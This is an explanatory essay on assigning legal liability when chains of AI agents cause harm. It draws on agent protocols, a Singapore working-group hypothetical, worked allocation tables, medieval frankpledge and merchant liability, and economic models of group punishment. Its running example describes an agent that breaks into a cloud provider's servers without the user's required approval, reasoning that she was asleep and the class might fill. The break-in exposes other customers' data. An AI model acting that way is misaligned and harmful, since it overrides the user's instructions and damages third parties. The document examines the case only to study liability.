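# Collective and joint liability as models for harms caused by chains of AI agents

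## How harm arises in a chain of agents, and the rules that could assign it

Collective and joint liability both make several parties answer for one harm. Under collective liability, every member of a group pays for what one member did. Under joint liability, a victim can demand the whole of the damages from any one of the responsible parties, and that party must then recover the others' shares itself. Both ideas bear on artificial intelligence because companies now sell AI agents that pass work to other companies' software. When such a chain does damage, the law has to settle which company pays. The answer also affects safety, because a company has less reason to prevent accidents if it expects somebody else to pay for them.

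### How one company's agent comes to use another's

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines an AI agent as a software system that uses a large language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) to plan and carry out its own actions towards goals that people set. The model plans the actions and carries them out through tools, which are ordinary pieces of software that search the web, change a database record or click a button on a page. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) says that agents can cause harm directly, whereas chatbots often cause it when a person acts on what they produce.

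Two open standards handle most of the connections discussed here. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to tools and databases. The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June, links an agent to other agents. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes an exchange in five steps:

1. The calling agent fetches an "Agent Card", a small file that the other agent's operator publishes, usually at a standard web address.
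2. It reads there what the remote agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
3. It authenticates and sends a message.
4. The remote agent answers at once or opens a task, which may pause until the caller supplies more information or credentials.
5. The remote agent returns its output, such as a document or an image.

All of this can happen while the software is running, with no person involved. Ghumare (2026) stresses in *A2A v1.0* that the caller gets a card, a task number and a series of status reports, but never the remote agent's model, tools, memory or plan. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the cloud data company Eon explains that in its own assistant, a customer's administrator pastes in a web address and credentials, and the next question can go to an agent whose source code Eon will never see. None of the main card fields that Rijo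 lists covers who pays if the task goes wrong.

Links between agents are still rarer than links to tools. Of the 30 prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 20 supported MCP and six, all business products, supported A2A. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations backed the standard by August 2026, though backing a standard is much easier than running agents on it.

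### The parties and what they control

Even an agent that never calls another agent usually has several companies behind it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community, from government, universities, law firms and industry, to identify these companies and what each can do about harm. The roles below follow IMDA's May 2026 discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*.

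| Party | Part in the chain | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying AI model | Training data and method, safety tests, built-in limits on unsafe output | How others adapt, prompt and use the model |
| Tool vendor | Supplies software that the agent calls in order to act | The tool's code, security and access limits | When the agent calls the tool, and in what context |
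| System provider | Builds an agent from a model and tools and offers it to others | Choice of tools, standing instructions, order of steps, features for human approval | How customers use the agent and rely on it; the quality of their data |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work for its own purposes | Permissions, choice of use, procedures for human oversight | Flaws in the system's design; outages of other companies' tools |
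| End user | Gives the agent its tasks | Prompts, monitoring, approval of proposed actions | Flaws in the system's design; outages of other companies' tools |

The IMDA paper treats these as archetypes, and one company can fill several of them. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent. Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot, is at the other extreme. Staufer and colleagues call an agent that a customer builds this way a joint product of the platform and the customer, in which neither side fully controls or can see the other's contribution.

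A model developer can change an agent's basic behaviour but has little idea where it will be used, while a deployer knows exactly where the agent is working but can change much less about it. Deployers may also be less able to pay for the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt the model for the settings in which harm occurs. A small firm is more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning too poor, too distant or too thinly capitalised to pay the damages it owes.

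### The case of Alice and the midnight class

A hypothetical case from the IMDA paper will serve as a running example. Company Y, a system provider, offers a personal assistant agent that can operate a computer. A model developer supplied the model, which looks at the screen and picks the next action. A tool vendor supplied the browser software that carries out the action. Y's terms of use allow everyday errands such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal activities. They also warn that the agent may sometimes take unexpected actions, and they make users responsible for what it does.

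Alice uses the agent for daily chores. She gives it a secure link to a document with her name, phone number and credit card details, including a payment limit. A cloud provider, Z, hosts the document. With every new task, Alice tells the agent to ask her permission before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, such as making a purchase or opening sensitive data that she has not already authorised.

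One day she tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that time, so the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the data, although Z has taken industry-standard security measures. The break-in prolongs the outage and costs Z money. It also exposes other customers' documents to the public, and some of those customers later lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent classed the break-in as a high-impact action that would normally require Alice's consent, then noted that Alice was asleep and the class might soon fill up. Z and the customers whose data leaked want compensation.

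The working group briefly considered treating Alice as a deployer, because she set the agent's goals and limits, but kept her as an end user. The case involves only one agent. If that agent had passed the booking to another company's agent over A2A, there would be even more possible defendants.

### Faulty parts, bad hand-offs and joint outcomes

Some harm comes from one faulty component. For example, a tool has a security hole, a model fails to follow an instruction, or a deployer lets an agent delete records that it only needed to read. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists a single inconsistent agent derailing a complex operation among the failures of multi-agent systems. Such a fault can at least be attributed to a particular party, even if a victim would struggle to find out which one.

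In a bad hand-off, each component works as its maker intended and the error arises in what passes between them. Eon's team encountered conditions that could cause this. The meaning of "active customer" can differ between teams and regions of the same company, so the right answer depends on who is asking. A2A has no standard place for the asker's identity. Without it, the remote agent answers as if to an anonymous service account, and its figure may be right for a different team from the one asking. Eon worked around this by putting the identity in a field meant for something else. That worked because Eon owned both ends of the exchange, which is not the case when the agents belong to separate companies.

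Hand-offs seem to fail often. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of seven multi-agent software frameworks. About 42% of failures came from specification and system design, such as ambiguous roles, and about 37% from misalignment between agents, such as lost information or conflicting assumptions. *ToMAS* (2026), citing the same classification of 1,642 annotated runs, attributes most of the failures to specification and coordination rather than to weak models. Only the 37% clearly comes from hand-offs, since a vague role is the fault of whoever wrote it. The runs recorded failed tasks, not injured outsiders, and models have improved a lot since. But better models may not be enough. In the studies in *Global Coherence* (2026), varying how the models ran did not remove the failures, but making some part of the system responsible for the missing information did.

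Harm is hardest to assign when no single component produced it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that such outcomes are possible. It calls a system unsafe if, at any step, one of its agents requests a program from a set of dangerous ones. It then constructs two families of agents, α and β, with numbered members. A pair αᵢ and βⱼ is unsafe exactly when i = j, even though each agent in a matching pair is safe on every input when it runs alone. Testing αₖ alone, however thoroughly, therefore cannot certify it for use in a chain, which might include βₖ. This is a problem in a market where agents find their partners at run time. The proof does not show that such pairs are common.

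Less formal work reaches similar conclusions. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that well-aligned models can together produce harmful results by amplifying one another's outputs or imitating one another. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that merely giving each user a separate agent can create coordination problems, such as when the agents share a computing cluster and their users want different things.

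Alice's case does not fit neatly into any one of these. The browser tool carried out the action the model selected. The model departed from an instruction, which looks like a faulty component. But the break-in also depended on a deadline, a sleeping user, an outage at Z and a system from Y that let the agent continue.

### Five rules and a $100,000 loss

An allocation rule determines who pays when several parties contributed to a harm. It usually works together with a standard of liability. Negligence makes a party liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies regardless of the care it took.

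Several liability, also called proportionate liability, makes each liable party pay only its own share. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full damages from any one of them, and the party that pays then has a claim for contribution against the others. The difference matters most when the harm is indivisible, meaning that it can't be split into parts that each party caused.

Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, answer for a wrong committed by another, usually an employee, even if the first party was not at fault. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that in US law the employee must have acted within the scope of the job, and that the rule does not apply to hiring an independent contractor. Courts look at the contract and at how much control the hiring party exercised.

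A legislature can instead put strict liability on one named party. That party may have to bear the whole loss, or it may be a front payer, which compensates the victim first and then recovers from the others. Finally, a group penalty falls on every member because of what one member did, whether or not the rest contributed, and the money need not go to the victim.

Suppose a chain of agents causes a loss of $100,000, and a court assigns 20% of the responsibility to the model developer, 50% to the tool vendor and 30% to the system provider. The tool vendor is insolvent and pays nothing.

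| Rule | Model developer bears | System provider bears | Victim goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several; victim collects from the model developer, which then claims contribution | $70,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| The same, if the law spreads the missing share over the solvent firms | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Vicarious liability of the system provider for the tool vendor; otherwise several | $20,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
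| Strict liability on the system provider alone | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| The same, with the system provider as front payer | $20,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Group penalty of $33,333 on each firm, paid to the victim | $33,333 | $33,333 | $33,334 |

Under several liability, the victim bears the risk that a firm goes bankrupt. Joint and several liability moves that risk to the solvent firms, so a developer with a fifth of the responsibility can have to pay 70% of the damages. The result under vicarious liability depends on the system provider having enough control over the tool vendor. If the vendor counts as an independent contractor, the victim again loses $50,000. Naming one party as liable helps only if that party has money. If the law had named the tool vendor, the victim would have received nothing.

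Several liability, contribution and the vicarious rule in this example all require someone to work out each firm's share. That may be feasible when a component is faulty, but it is hard to see what the percentages would measure when no single component produced the outcome. Under a negligence standard, if every firm took reasonable care, none is liable and the victim bears the full $100,000.

### Compensation and prevention

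Liability serves two main aims here. Compensation restores the victim as far as money can, and prevention gives the parties a reason to avoid the harm. A system can compensate without preventing harm, as when a public fund pays every victim in full but gives no company a reason to change its design. Prevention is the main concern from here on.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law, gives a useful test. When several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule under which one of them pays nothing encourages that party to take too little care. Strict liability on the system provider fails this test because the model developer pays $0, at least if the two firms have no contract that passes the cost back. Every rule fails it for the tool vendor, which is insolvent. The best the law can do there may be to charge the vendor's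 share to a business partner, which then has a reason to choose its vendors carefully or monitor them.

The evidence on whether firms would do so is mostly indirect. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for systems of this kind, so nobody can compare accident rates under different rules. The historical record comes closest to a long trial. Records of frankpledge, the medieval English system that grouped men to stand surety for one another's appearance in court, can show what mutual policing required, though among neighbours rather than companies. Economic models can show how much care each firm would take under a given rule, if their assumptions about what firms can observe and afford hold. Experiments on group penalties can test whether people respond as the models predict, though usually with much smaller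 stakes.

Where the law of joint liability has changed, researchers can compare real defendants before and after, provided they can separate the law's effect from everything else that changed. Industries whose members already pay for one another's failures can show what firms demand in return, such as inspections or entry requirements. Recorded incidents with AI agents show who has borne the cost so far, and experiments on tracing faults show whether anyone could calculate the shares in the table above. Statutes and legal analysis establish which rules a court could apply today. Contracts and insurance policies also matter, because they can move the cost to another party after the law has assigned it.

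## The historical record: frankpledge and other groups that answered for their members

Frankpledge, a system of mutual surety, was compulsory across much of medieval England. If a man accused of a crime did not appear in court, his whole group paid a fine. A law book of 1114–1118 contains the first mention of the system, and some manors still had frankpledge groups in the late fifteenth century. Historians have studied it in depth at least since Morris's *The frankpledge system* (1910). Two other medieval arrangements made a community pay for what one person did. The hundred, a district within a county, could owe money for an unsolved killing or robbery, and a trading town might have to pay its merchants' debts to outsiders.

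### How frankpledge worked

Pollock and Maitland's *History of English Law Before the Time of Edward I* sets out the rules of frankpledge given in Bracton, a thirteenth-century legal treatise. Every male aged twelve or over, free or unfree, had to belong to a tithing, with several exceptions. In much of the country, a tithing was a group of ten or a dozen men, headed by a member with a title such as chief pledge or tithingman. In the far south and parts of the west, the whole village was the tithing.

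The township, meaning the inhabitants of a village as a body, had to make sure that everyone who belonged in a tithing was in one, including newcomers. According to Summerson's *Maitland and the Criminal Law in the Age of Bracton* (1996), a village faced a penalty if it let someone settle there without enrolling him in a tithing.

Twice a year the sheriff, the king's officer in the county, held a special court in each hundred to check that the tithings were full. This inspection was called the view of frankpledge. All members were supposed to attend, but usually only the chief pledges came, often with money in place of their men. Over time the chief pledges also became responsible for reporting offences in their tithings.

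If a member was accused, the tithing had to produce him in court. A tithing that did so paid nothing, however little it had done to restrain him beforehand. If he had fled, the king's travelling justices fined the tithing. In some versions of the system, the remaining members could avoid the fine by swearing that they had no part in his escape. The fine went to the king, or to a lord who held the court in his place, so it did not compensate the victim.

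Other people and groups answered where the tithing did not:

| Situation | Who answered |
|---|---|
| The accused belonged to a tithing and did not appear | The tithing |
| He should have belonged to a tithing but did not | The township |
| He was a servant or retainer in someone's household | The head of the household |
| He was a freeholder, or a townsman with fixed property | No group; his land served as the pledge |
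| Someone was killed in the daytime and the township did not arrest the killer | The township |
| Nobody produced the killer, and the victim's family did not prove that he was English | The hundred |
| Nobody produced the robbers (from 1285) | The hundred |

Women did not belong to tithings, and their husbands had to produce them. Summerson mentions Ivo de Clifford, whose wife Milisent fled after committing arson. The justices at Gloucester in 1221 insisted that Ivo bring her in.

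The murder fine, which a hundred paid for an unsolved killing, began as protection for the Norman conquerors, so proof that the dead man was English cancelled it. The Statute of Winchester (1285) then made the hundred liable for robberies if it did not produce the robbers. A hundred could contain many villages, most of which had nothing to do with the crime and little chance of preventing it. Some lords obtained exemptions for their own land, and Pollock and Maitland point out that each exemption increased what the neighbouring villages had to pay. Under joint and several liability, an insolvent firm's share similarly falls on the solvent firms.

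### What the court records show

Pollock and Maitland found so many of these fines in the rolls of the travelling justices that they considered strict enforcement beyond doubt. The fines were therefore routine, but their number doesn't show what proportion of missing suspects led to one.

Summerson counts 129 people whom the justices at the 1221 Gloucestershire session ordered to be summoned for homicide and outlawed if they stayed away. The count for the county's next recorded session, in 1248, is 102. Some of these fugitives were probably strangers who had never belonged to a local tithing, so the figures are not a count of tithings that failed. Still, many suspected killers evidently got away despite the threat of a fine. Summerson attributes this to the woods and heath surrounding the villages and hamlets, where a suspect could easily escape and stay away.

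Historians disagree about whether this amounts to failure. Pollock and Maitland thought medieval criminal law "exceedingly inefficient", because few criminals reached the gallows. Summerson replies that hanging is the wrong measure, since juries often did not want a killer to die and described brawls as self-defence to spare him. On this view, the system worked through publicity and exclusion. The county court called a suspect's name at four successive sessions and outlawed him at the fifth if he still had not come. By then everyone knew who he was and he could not safely go home, which protected his own village, though perhaps not the place he went to next.

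The records can't show whether men in tithings committed fewer robberies than they otherwise would have. Shropshire, Westmorland and probably the whole of the far north had no frankpledge, so in principle they could serve as a comparison group, but these border counties differed from the rest of England in many other ways. The rolls also count accusations rather than crimes, and a village that policed itself well might have reported more crimes.

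By the fourteenth century, some views of frankpledge had little to do with suspects. Marshall's *The View of Frankpledge in the Chilterns* describes one that the Earl of Oxford held at Chesham, Buckinghamshire, at Easter 1330. The chief pledges paid five shillings and ninepence, at three farthings a head, which works out at 92 men and boys. Ten items dealt with matters such as ditches, mills and roads, including pigsties that people had put on the road. The court then listed 88 males who were not in a tithing and fined 76 of them a penny each. Most seem to have come from a neighbouring manor whose tithings the Earl was bringing under his own court. Marshall describes no fine at this view for failing to produce a suspect. The same court had fined eight chief pledges five years earlier, but for leaving men out of their tithings.

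### Why frankpledge decayed

The usual explanations for the decline of frankpledge are that royal government grew, private lords took over the views, and people moved around more, especially after the Black Death of 1348–49. Constables working under justices of the peace gradually took over the policing. Lords had a financial motive for taking over the views, which brought in fees and fines. *Kent Hundred Rolls Local Government and Corruption in the Thirteenth Century* adds that lords took over new royal procedures to strengthen their hold on their tenants.

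The Chesham figures fit the part about mobility and plague less well. Marshall calculates from the payments per head that 126 people were in tithings in 1314, 77 in 1338, 65 in 1390 and 128 in 1467. The steep fall began well before the plague, and enrolment later recovered completely. Tithings lasted as long elsewhere. Merton Historical Society's *Medieval Morden* lists chief pledges and their fellow members in a Surrey village for 1467–1481. Many of the manor courts that had run the views survived much longer. *Governing England through the Manor Courts, 1550-1850* (Waddell, 2012) finds that they adapted to what local tenants wanted.

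In Chesham, at least, men kept enrolling in the groups and paying their farthings long after other officers had begun to take over the work of catching criminals. A register can apparently last for generations as a source of revenue while doing little to make people behave.

### Towns that answered for their traders' debts

Medieval merchants had a different problem. A lender who gave credit to a stranger from another town could not expect much from the stranger's home court, which the local elite ran in its own interest. Avner Greif, an economic historian, in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, argues that towns solved this through what he calls the community responsibility system. Suppose a trader from Pisa defaults on a debt to a Florentine:

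1. The lender complains to the court in Florence, which checks the claim.
2. If the claim holds up, the court seizes the goods of any Pisans in its territory and demands compensation from Pisa.
3. Pisa's court makes its own check. If it agrees, it pays Florence and charges the defaulter for the debt and the costs.
4. Florence pays the lender and returns the goods.
5. If Pisa refuses to pay, Florence keeps the goods and the two towns stop trading for a time.

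Pisa's court pays because it is biased towards Pisans. One defaulter gains by cheating, but every other Pisan merchant stands to lose. In Greif's model, the arrangement holds under two conditions. The debtor's town must value its future trade and the seized goods more than the cost of checking the claim and paying it. The lender's town must value future trade more than what it could gain by keeping all the goods. The model also explains why innocent traders sometimes suffered. When two honest courts disagree about what happened, trade has to stop temporarily to deter either of them from lying.

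Towns could pass the cost on to the person at fault. In several English boroughs, the town acted as a front payer, paying a foreign creditor from its own funds and then claiming double the amount from the debtor. Under the charters of Pontefract (1194), Leeds (1208) and Great Yarmouth (1272), a debtor whose default led to the seizure of a neighbour's goods had to compensate the neighbour. If he refused, the town confiscated his property and expelled him.

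There is good evidence that towns used the system. Of the 44 surviving commercial treaties that Florence made before 1300, 33 regulate it. By 1256, charters allowing such seizures covered towns with about 65% of England's urban population. Greif also finds 36 disputes, seizures or breaks in trade involving Florence between 1280 and 1298. University students, who had neither lent nor borrowed, also asked for immunity from seizure.

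But Greif finds the system only where a court could easily verify a default, such as an unpaid debt. He finds no sign that it covered agency relationships, in which one party has wide latitude to decide how to act. AI agents are useful because they have that latitude. In Alice's case, a court would instead have to judge whether an agent should have stopped and waited for her to wake up.

### How growth and anonymity undermined the merchants' system

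In *On the Social Foundations and Historical Development of Institutions* (1997), Greif names community size, differences among members and movement between communities as important causes of the shift to individual responsibility. The system had encouraged trade, which made towns larger and their members harder to identify. Medieval traders had no identity documents with pictures, so they proved where they came from by lodging with fellow townsmen or having them witness a contract. As towns grew, a man from the surrounding countryside could pass himself off as a citizen, borrow money and disappear beyond the reach of the town's court.

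A case at the fair of St Ives in 1275 shows how confusing this became. The court held some Leicester merchants liable for the debt of Thomas Coventry of Leicester. They swore that he had never been a member of their community. Shortly afterwards, Thomas came to the fair, admitted that he was from Leicester, and sued the people who had brought the claim. Merchants also looked for alternatives. English lenders could pay to register a debt with the royal chancery, which let them enforce it against the borrower's own property. The rolls contain one such debt for 1257 and 43 for 1271.

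The system also lost political support. Wealthy merchants could borrow on their own reputations, so they gained little from the shared guarantee, yet they had the most goods abroad for a foreign court to seize. Once they controlled Florence, they negotiated treaties to end the system. Less established traders, who relied on the town's reputation, had less political influence. An arrangement among AI companies could divide its members in the same way. A large, wealthy developer gains little from guaranteeing small tool vendors, whereas a new vendor might find no customers without such a guarantee.

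England abolished communal liability for debt in 1275. According to a statute passed eight years later, merchants had become poorer because they had no quick way to recover what they had lent. Something similar happened at the Champagne fairs in France, where the king moved legal authority to royal officials, decided in 1326 that trade had suffered, and restored the old system. Of everything in the record, these two cases come closest to showing that group liability made a difference, but they are only evidence of what rulers thought had hurt trade, at a time when war and taxation also affected it.

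Edwards and Ogilvie have criticized Greif's use of medieval records about another group, the Maghribi traders. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, they deny that there is any real evidence for the private "coalition" through which Greif says these traders enforced contracts. Greif rejects this in *The Maghribi traders*. The dispute does not concern the town charters and treaties, which show that the rule existed and that towns acted on it, though not how much lending would have taken place without it.

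### What the groups relied on, and whether agent chains have it

**Fixed membership.** Most villagers had little expectation of moving, as Williamson (1985) observes in *Dispute Settlement in the Manorial Court*, and the tithing turned their neighbours' opinion of them into a formal institution. Joining another trading town was possible, but Genoa took three years to grant citizenship and Venice required at least ten years of taxes. A chain of agents may exist only for the few minutes a task takes, and its members may never meet again. The companies behind the agents last longer, so any modern group would have to consist of companies. A marketplace or an industry body could provide that stable membership.

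In the open-field villages that Pollock and Maitland describe, a man with thirty acres held them as forty or fifty strips scattered among everyone else's, so he saw his neighbours daily and could hardly avoid knowing what they were doing. Keeping watch was harder in towns. In 1221 the jurors of Bridgnorth complained that the sheriff expected them to do the impossible and follow the trail of stolen cattle through the middle of the town. Companies whose agents work together over A2A have no such view of one another. Shared logs could give them some of the knowledge that villagers had, but the companies would have to agree to keep and exchange those logs, and competitors have reasons not to.

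Medieval towns had much more power than tithings to discipline or expel their members. A town could fine a defaulter or throw him out. A tithing had less control because a lord or his steward generally put men into it, and the other members could not refuse them. Pollock and Maitland mention a chief pledge paying his lord a few pence to have a man removed, presumably a troublemaker. Frankpledge thus made people pay for neighbours they had not chosen and could not easily remove.

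A company that builds agents is in a better position, since it can refuse to connect to a supplier. But exclusion hurts a supplier only if it can't come back under another name. A merchant expelled from Leeds lost his livelihood there, while an excluded supplier can set up a new company and publish a new Agent Card for very little money.

Medieval kings relied on groups because they had few officials who could find a suspect themselves. Communal liability gradually lost ground in England as the Crown became better at enforcing debts against individuals, but 35% of the London mayor's surviving letters on economic matters from 1360 to 1370 still dealt with it. In Germany, where no central ruler could offer a replacement, towns were still using it in the fifteenth century.

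Modern courts are far stronger than medieval ones, so the case for making a whole group pay is weaker when ordinary records can identify the company at fault. The case is better when the operator is anonymous or beyond the court's reach. A claimant may then be about as helpless as a medieval lender, while the company that chose to deal with that operator at least had a chance to ask who it was.

### A duty to identify the responsible agent or pay

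The closest modern equivalent of frankpledge would therefore leave out most of the group. If something goes wrong, a company that brought another company's agent into a task would have to identify who runs that agent or pay for the damage itself.

Suppose Alice's assistant had passed her booking to a second agent, which it found through an Agent Card, and the second agent broke into Z's servers. Z would bring its claim to Y, the assistant's provider. Y could discharge the claim by naming the company that ran the second agent and handing over records good enough for Z to sue it. Otherwise, Y would pay Z's losses. If the second agent had used a third, the second agent's operator would face the same choice. The loss would fall on the first company in the chain that could not identify whom it had dealt with.

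This gives Y a clear reason to keep records and avoid anonymous partners, both of which it can control, unlike the inner workings of somebody else's agent. The rule gives Y much less reason to check whether an identifiable partner is any good, because Y escapes liability by naming it, just as a tithing escaped by handing over a murderer. Any pressure to design safely has to come from what happens to the named company afterwards. If that company is solvent and the law holds it liable, the duty to identify makes the threat of liability more credible. If it is a shell with no money, Z can identify it but can't recover compensation from it.

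Medieval law had a partial answer to that problem. A freeholder did not need a tithing, because the court could seize his land. By analogy, Y could escape payment only if the company it named had assets, insurance or a bond large enough to cover the claim. Y would then have to check its partners' finances as well as their identities. That would probably keep some small vendors out of the market, including careful ones.

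The size of the payment matters too. A company may treat a small fixed fine as a business expense and let its records lapse, but liability for the victim's whole loss could bankrupt a provider whose only fault was one missing log. The medieval fines offer little help in choosing between these, because they punished the failure to produce a man and were not meant to match the harm he had done.

A duty to identify the culprit does not work when there is no single culprit. In the pairs of agents described earlier, each agent is safe alone and dangerous only with its partner. Y could name the company behind the second agent, but that company could truthfully reply that its agent had never done anything dangerous until it interacted with Y's. The duty would either let Y off for naming a company no more responsible than Y itself, or make Y pay every time because there was no guilty party to name.

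## Economic models of punishing a group for one unknown offender

Sometimes outsiders know that one of several firms caused a harm but can't tell which. Suppose five companies' agents work on a task, one of them leaks a customer's data, and only the companies hold the logs. A regulator could pay for an investigation and penalise the likeliest culprit, or skip the investigation and penalise all five. Miceli and Segerson (2004) modelled this choice in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*. They assume that a single offender hides among the innocent members of a group, which they define as the smallest one certain to contain the offender.

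### Searching for one firm or penalising all of them

A simpler version of the model appears in Miceli (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*. It uses five quantities:

- B is the benefit to society of punishing the true offender, whether through deterrence, retribution or compensation.
- k is the cost to society of each innocent member who pays.
- n is the number of members.
- p is the probability that a search picks the right member.
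- c is the cost of the search, which rises with the accuracy of the search and the size of the group.

An enforcer that searches always punishes exactly one member, who may be the wrong one. The expected net benefit is

pB − (1 − p)k − c.

A group penalty always reaches the offender, but n − 1 innocent members pay too. Its net benefit is

B − (n − 1)k.

The group penalty therefore beats the search when

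(1 − p)B + c > (n − 2 + p)k.

The left side is what the enforcer gains by not searching, since it never misses the offender and saves the cost of the search. The right side is the cost of penalizing additional innocent members. If that cost is zero, the group penalty is always better than searching. If it is so high that (n − 1)k exceeds B, a group penalty is worse than punishing nobody.

In an invented example with the five companies, punishing the right one is worth $100,000, and each wrongly punished company costs society $10,000. An investigation costs $20,000 and leads to punishing the right company 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. Investigating is worth $70,000 − $3,000 − $20,000 = $47,000, while punishing all five is worth $100,000 − $40,000 = $60,000. Small changes to these figures can reverse the result.

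| Case | Search for one firm | Penalise every firm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $47,000 | $60,000 |
| Eight firms, and the search costs $25,000 | $42,000 | $30,000 |
| Better logs: the search costs $5,000 and is right 95% of the time | $89,500 | $60,000 |
| Each wrongly punished firm costs society $20,000 | $44,000 | $20,000 |
| No search: the regulator picks one firm by lot | $12,000 | $60,000 |

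A larger group makes both options worse, because the group penalty falls on more innocent firms and the search for the offender is harder. Miceli and Segerson therefore find that group size has no clear effect on which option is better. In this example, each extra firm lowers the value of the group penalty by $10,000, so the penalty becomes less attractive relative to the search unless that firm also adds at least $10,000 to the cost of the search.

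Logs are the most important factor in the table. A regulator has little reason to penalise the whole chain if it can get reliable records cheaply, but it has more reason if the records are poor, and firms control how good their records are.

### Why deterrence alone does not favour the group

Miceli and Segerson also let the enforcer choose the size of the fine, and they compare two aims. An enforcer concerned with fairness wants a punishment that fits an offence already committed, and a group penalty can achieve this better than a search for the offender if searching works badly. An enforcer concerned with deterrence wants potential offenders to expect a large enough fine. In the model, a group penalty never achieves this better than a well-chosen search, even though it threatens more people.

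A lottery can deter companies just as well as a group penalty. A regulator could fine each of the five companies $20,000, or draw lots and fine one of them $100,000. Either way, a company that is thinking of skipping a safety test expects to pay $20,000 if something goes wrong, and the four innocent companies expect to pay $80,000 between them. The group penalty is thus no better than the lottery, and the regulator can improve on the lottery with any investigation worth its cost.

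This result depends on the unlucky company being able to pay $100,000 and on the other four having no influence over the offender. Both assumptions are doubtful for a chain of AI agents, where a small tool vendor may have very little money and the system provider chose that vendor's tool.

### Choosing how many firms to penalise

Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, let the enforcer decide how many group members to punish, as well as how much to fine them and how hard to search for the offender. They write about criminal enforcement and stress that they are explaining group punishment, not recommending it.

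In the main example, one of 200 protesters does $500 of damage. If fines cost society nothing, the police can deter the offender without investigating. They could fine all 200 protesters $500 each, fine 50 of them $2,000 each at random, or fine one at random $100,000. In every case, a protester thinking of breaking a window expects to pay $500. In general, the number of people fined times the fine must equal the group's size times the harm.

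The number of people the police must fine then depends on how much people can pay. If the poorest protester has $2,000, the police need to fine at least 50 people. If the poorest has only $400, even fining everyone the maximum deters too little. Dillbary and Miceli conclude that group punishment can partly make up for offenders' inability to pay the full penalty.

For five companies and a $100,000 loss, the fines would have to total $500,000. If the poorest company could pay $250,000, the regulator could fine two companies $250,000 each. If it could pay only $50,000, even fining all five companies $50,000 each would be too weak a threat. A tool vendor with $50,000 to lose does not become more careful because a model developer pays $50,000 too, unless the developer can put pressure on the vendor. Ordinary civil damages are also limited to the victim's loss, so five companies that shared the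 $100,000 equally would expect to pay only $20,000 each.

The results change when punishing innocent people counts as a harm. The enforcer should then either punish one person or set the fine at its maximum. Suppose the police have narrowed the 200 protesters to 50, with an even chance that the offender is among them, and plan to fine each $500. They could instead fine 25 people $1,000. The offender's expected fine would still be $250 if the chance of including the offender fell to 25%. But the police would drop the least likely suspects first, so the chance should fall by less than half. The expected fine would then exceed $250, and the police could spend less on the search without weakening deterrence. A regulator dealing with an agent chain could similarly start by ruling out any vendor whose tool the agent never called, which would cost almost nothing to check if the logs are available.

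### Ybarra v. Spangard: making the group explain itself

Group liability may also persuade people who know what happened to talk. The best-known legal example began in 1939, when Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed at a California hospital. He testified that the anaesthetist laid him back against two hard objects at the top of his shoulders. He woke with a sharp pain near his right shoulder, and later he could not lift or rotate the arm. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say who had injured him or how. He sued the doctors, the nurses and the hospital's owner, but the trial court dismissed the case.

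In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court revived Ybarra's lawsuit under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer negligence from the kind of accident that occurred. The defendants objected that they worked for different employers and that Ybarra had not linked any one of them to the injury. The court replied that they, unlike Ybarra, had access to the evidence. It therefore placed "the burden of initial explanation" on anyone who had controlled his body or the instruments that might have hurt him. The court limited its ruling to patients who suffer unusual injuries while unconscious and under treatment.

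Miceli thinks the staff presumably knew who was responsible, so the threat of paying together might have made somebody speak, but it did not. The California Courts of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949) describes the second trial, at which everyone who had attended the patient testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge held all the defendants liable, including the owner, who had not been in the room, and the appeal court upheld the judgment. Ybarra won, but nobody ever identified a culprit. The judge had accepted that the staff's accounts might be honest and that something could have happened without their noticing, in which case the threat could not have made them reveal who was responsible.

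In Alice's case, the cloud provider Z is in a position similar to Ybarra's. Z can see that an agent broke into its servers, but Y and its suppliers hold the records of why it did. A duty to explain might work better on them than it did on the surgical team, because software can log an event that no person noticed. But the ruling in *Ybarra* depended on the injury being a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence, and courts know much less about what normally happens when agents from several companies interact than about what normally happens in surgery.

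### Levmore's larger threat

*Ybarra* gave the guilty person a good reason to keep quiet. If five people share a $500 judgment equally, the culprit pays $100 by staying silent and $500 by confessing. In *Gomorrah to Ybarra and More*, the legal scholar Levmore (1995) considered a harsher rule he called "overextraction", under which each member would owe more than the whole harm, say $600, unless the group revealed the offender. The culprit would then save $100 by confessing, and the others would have a much stronger reason to name him.

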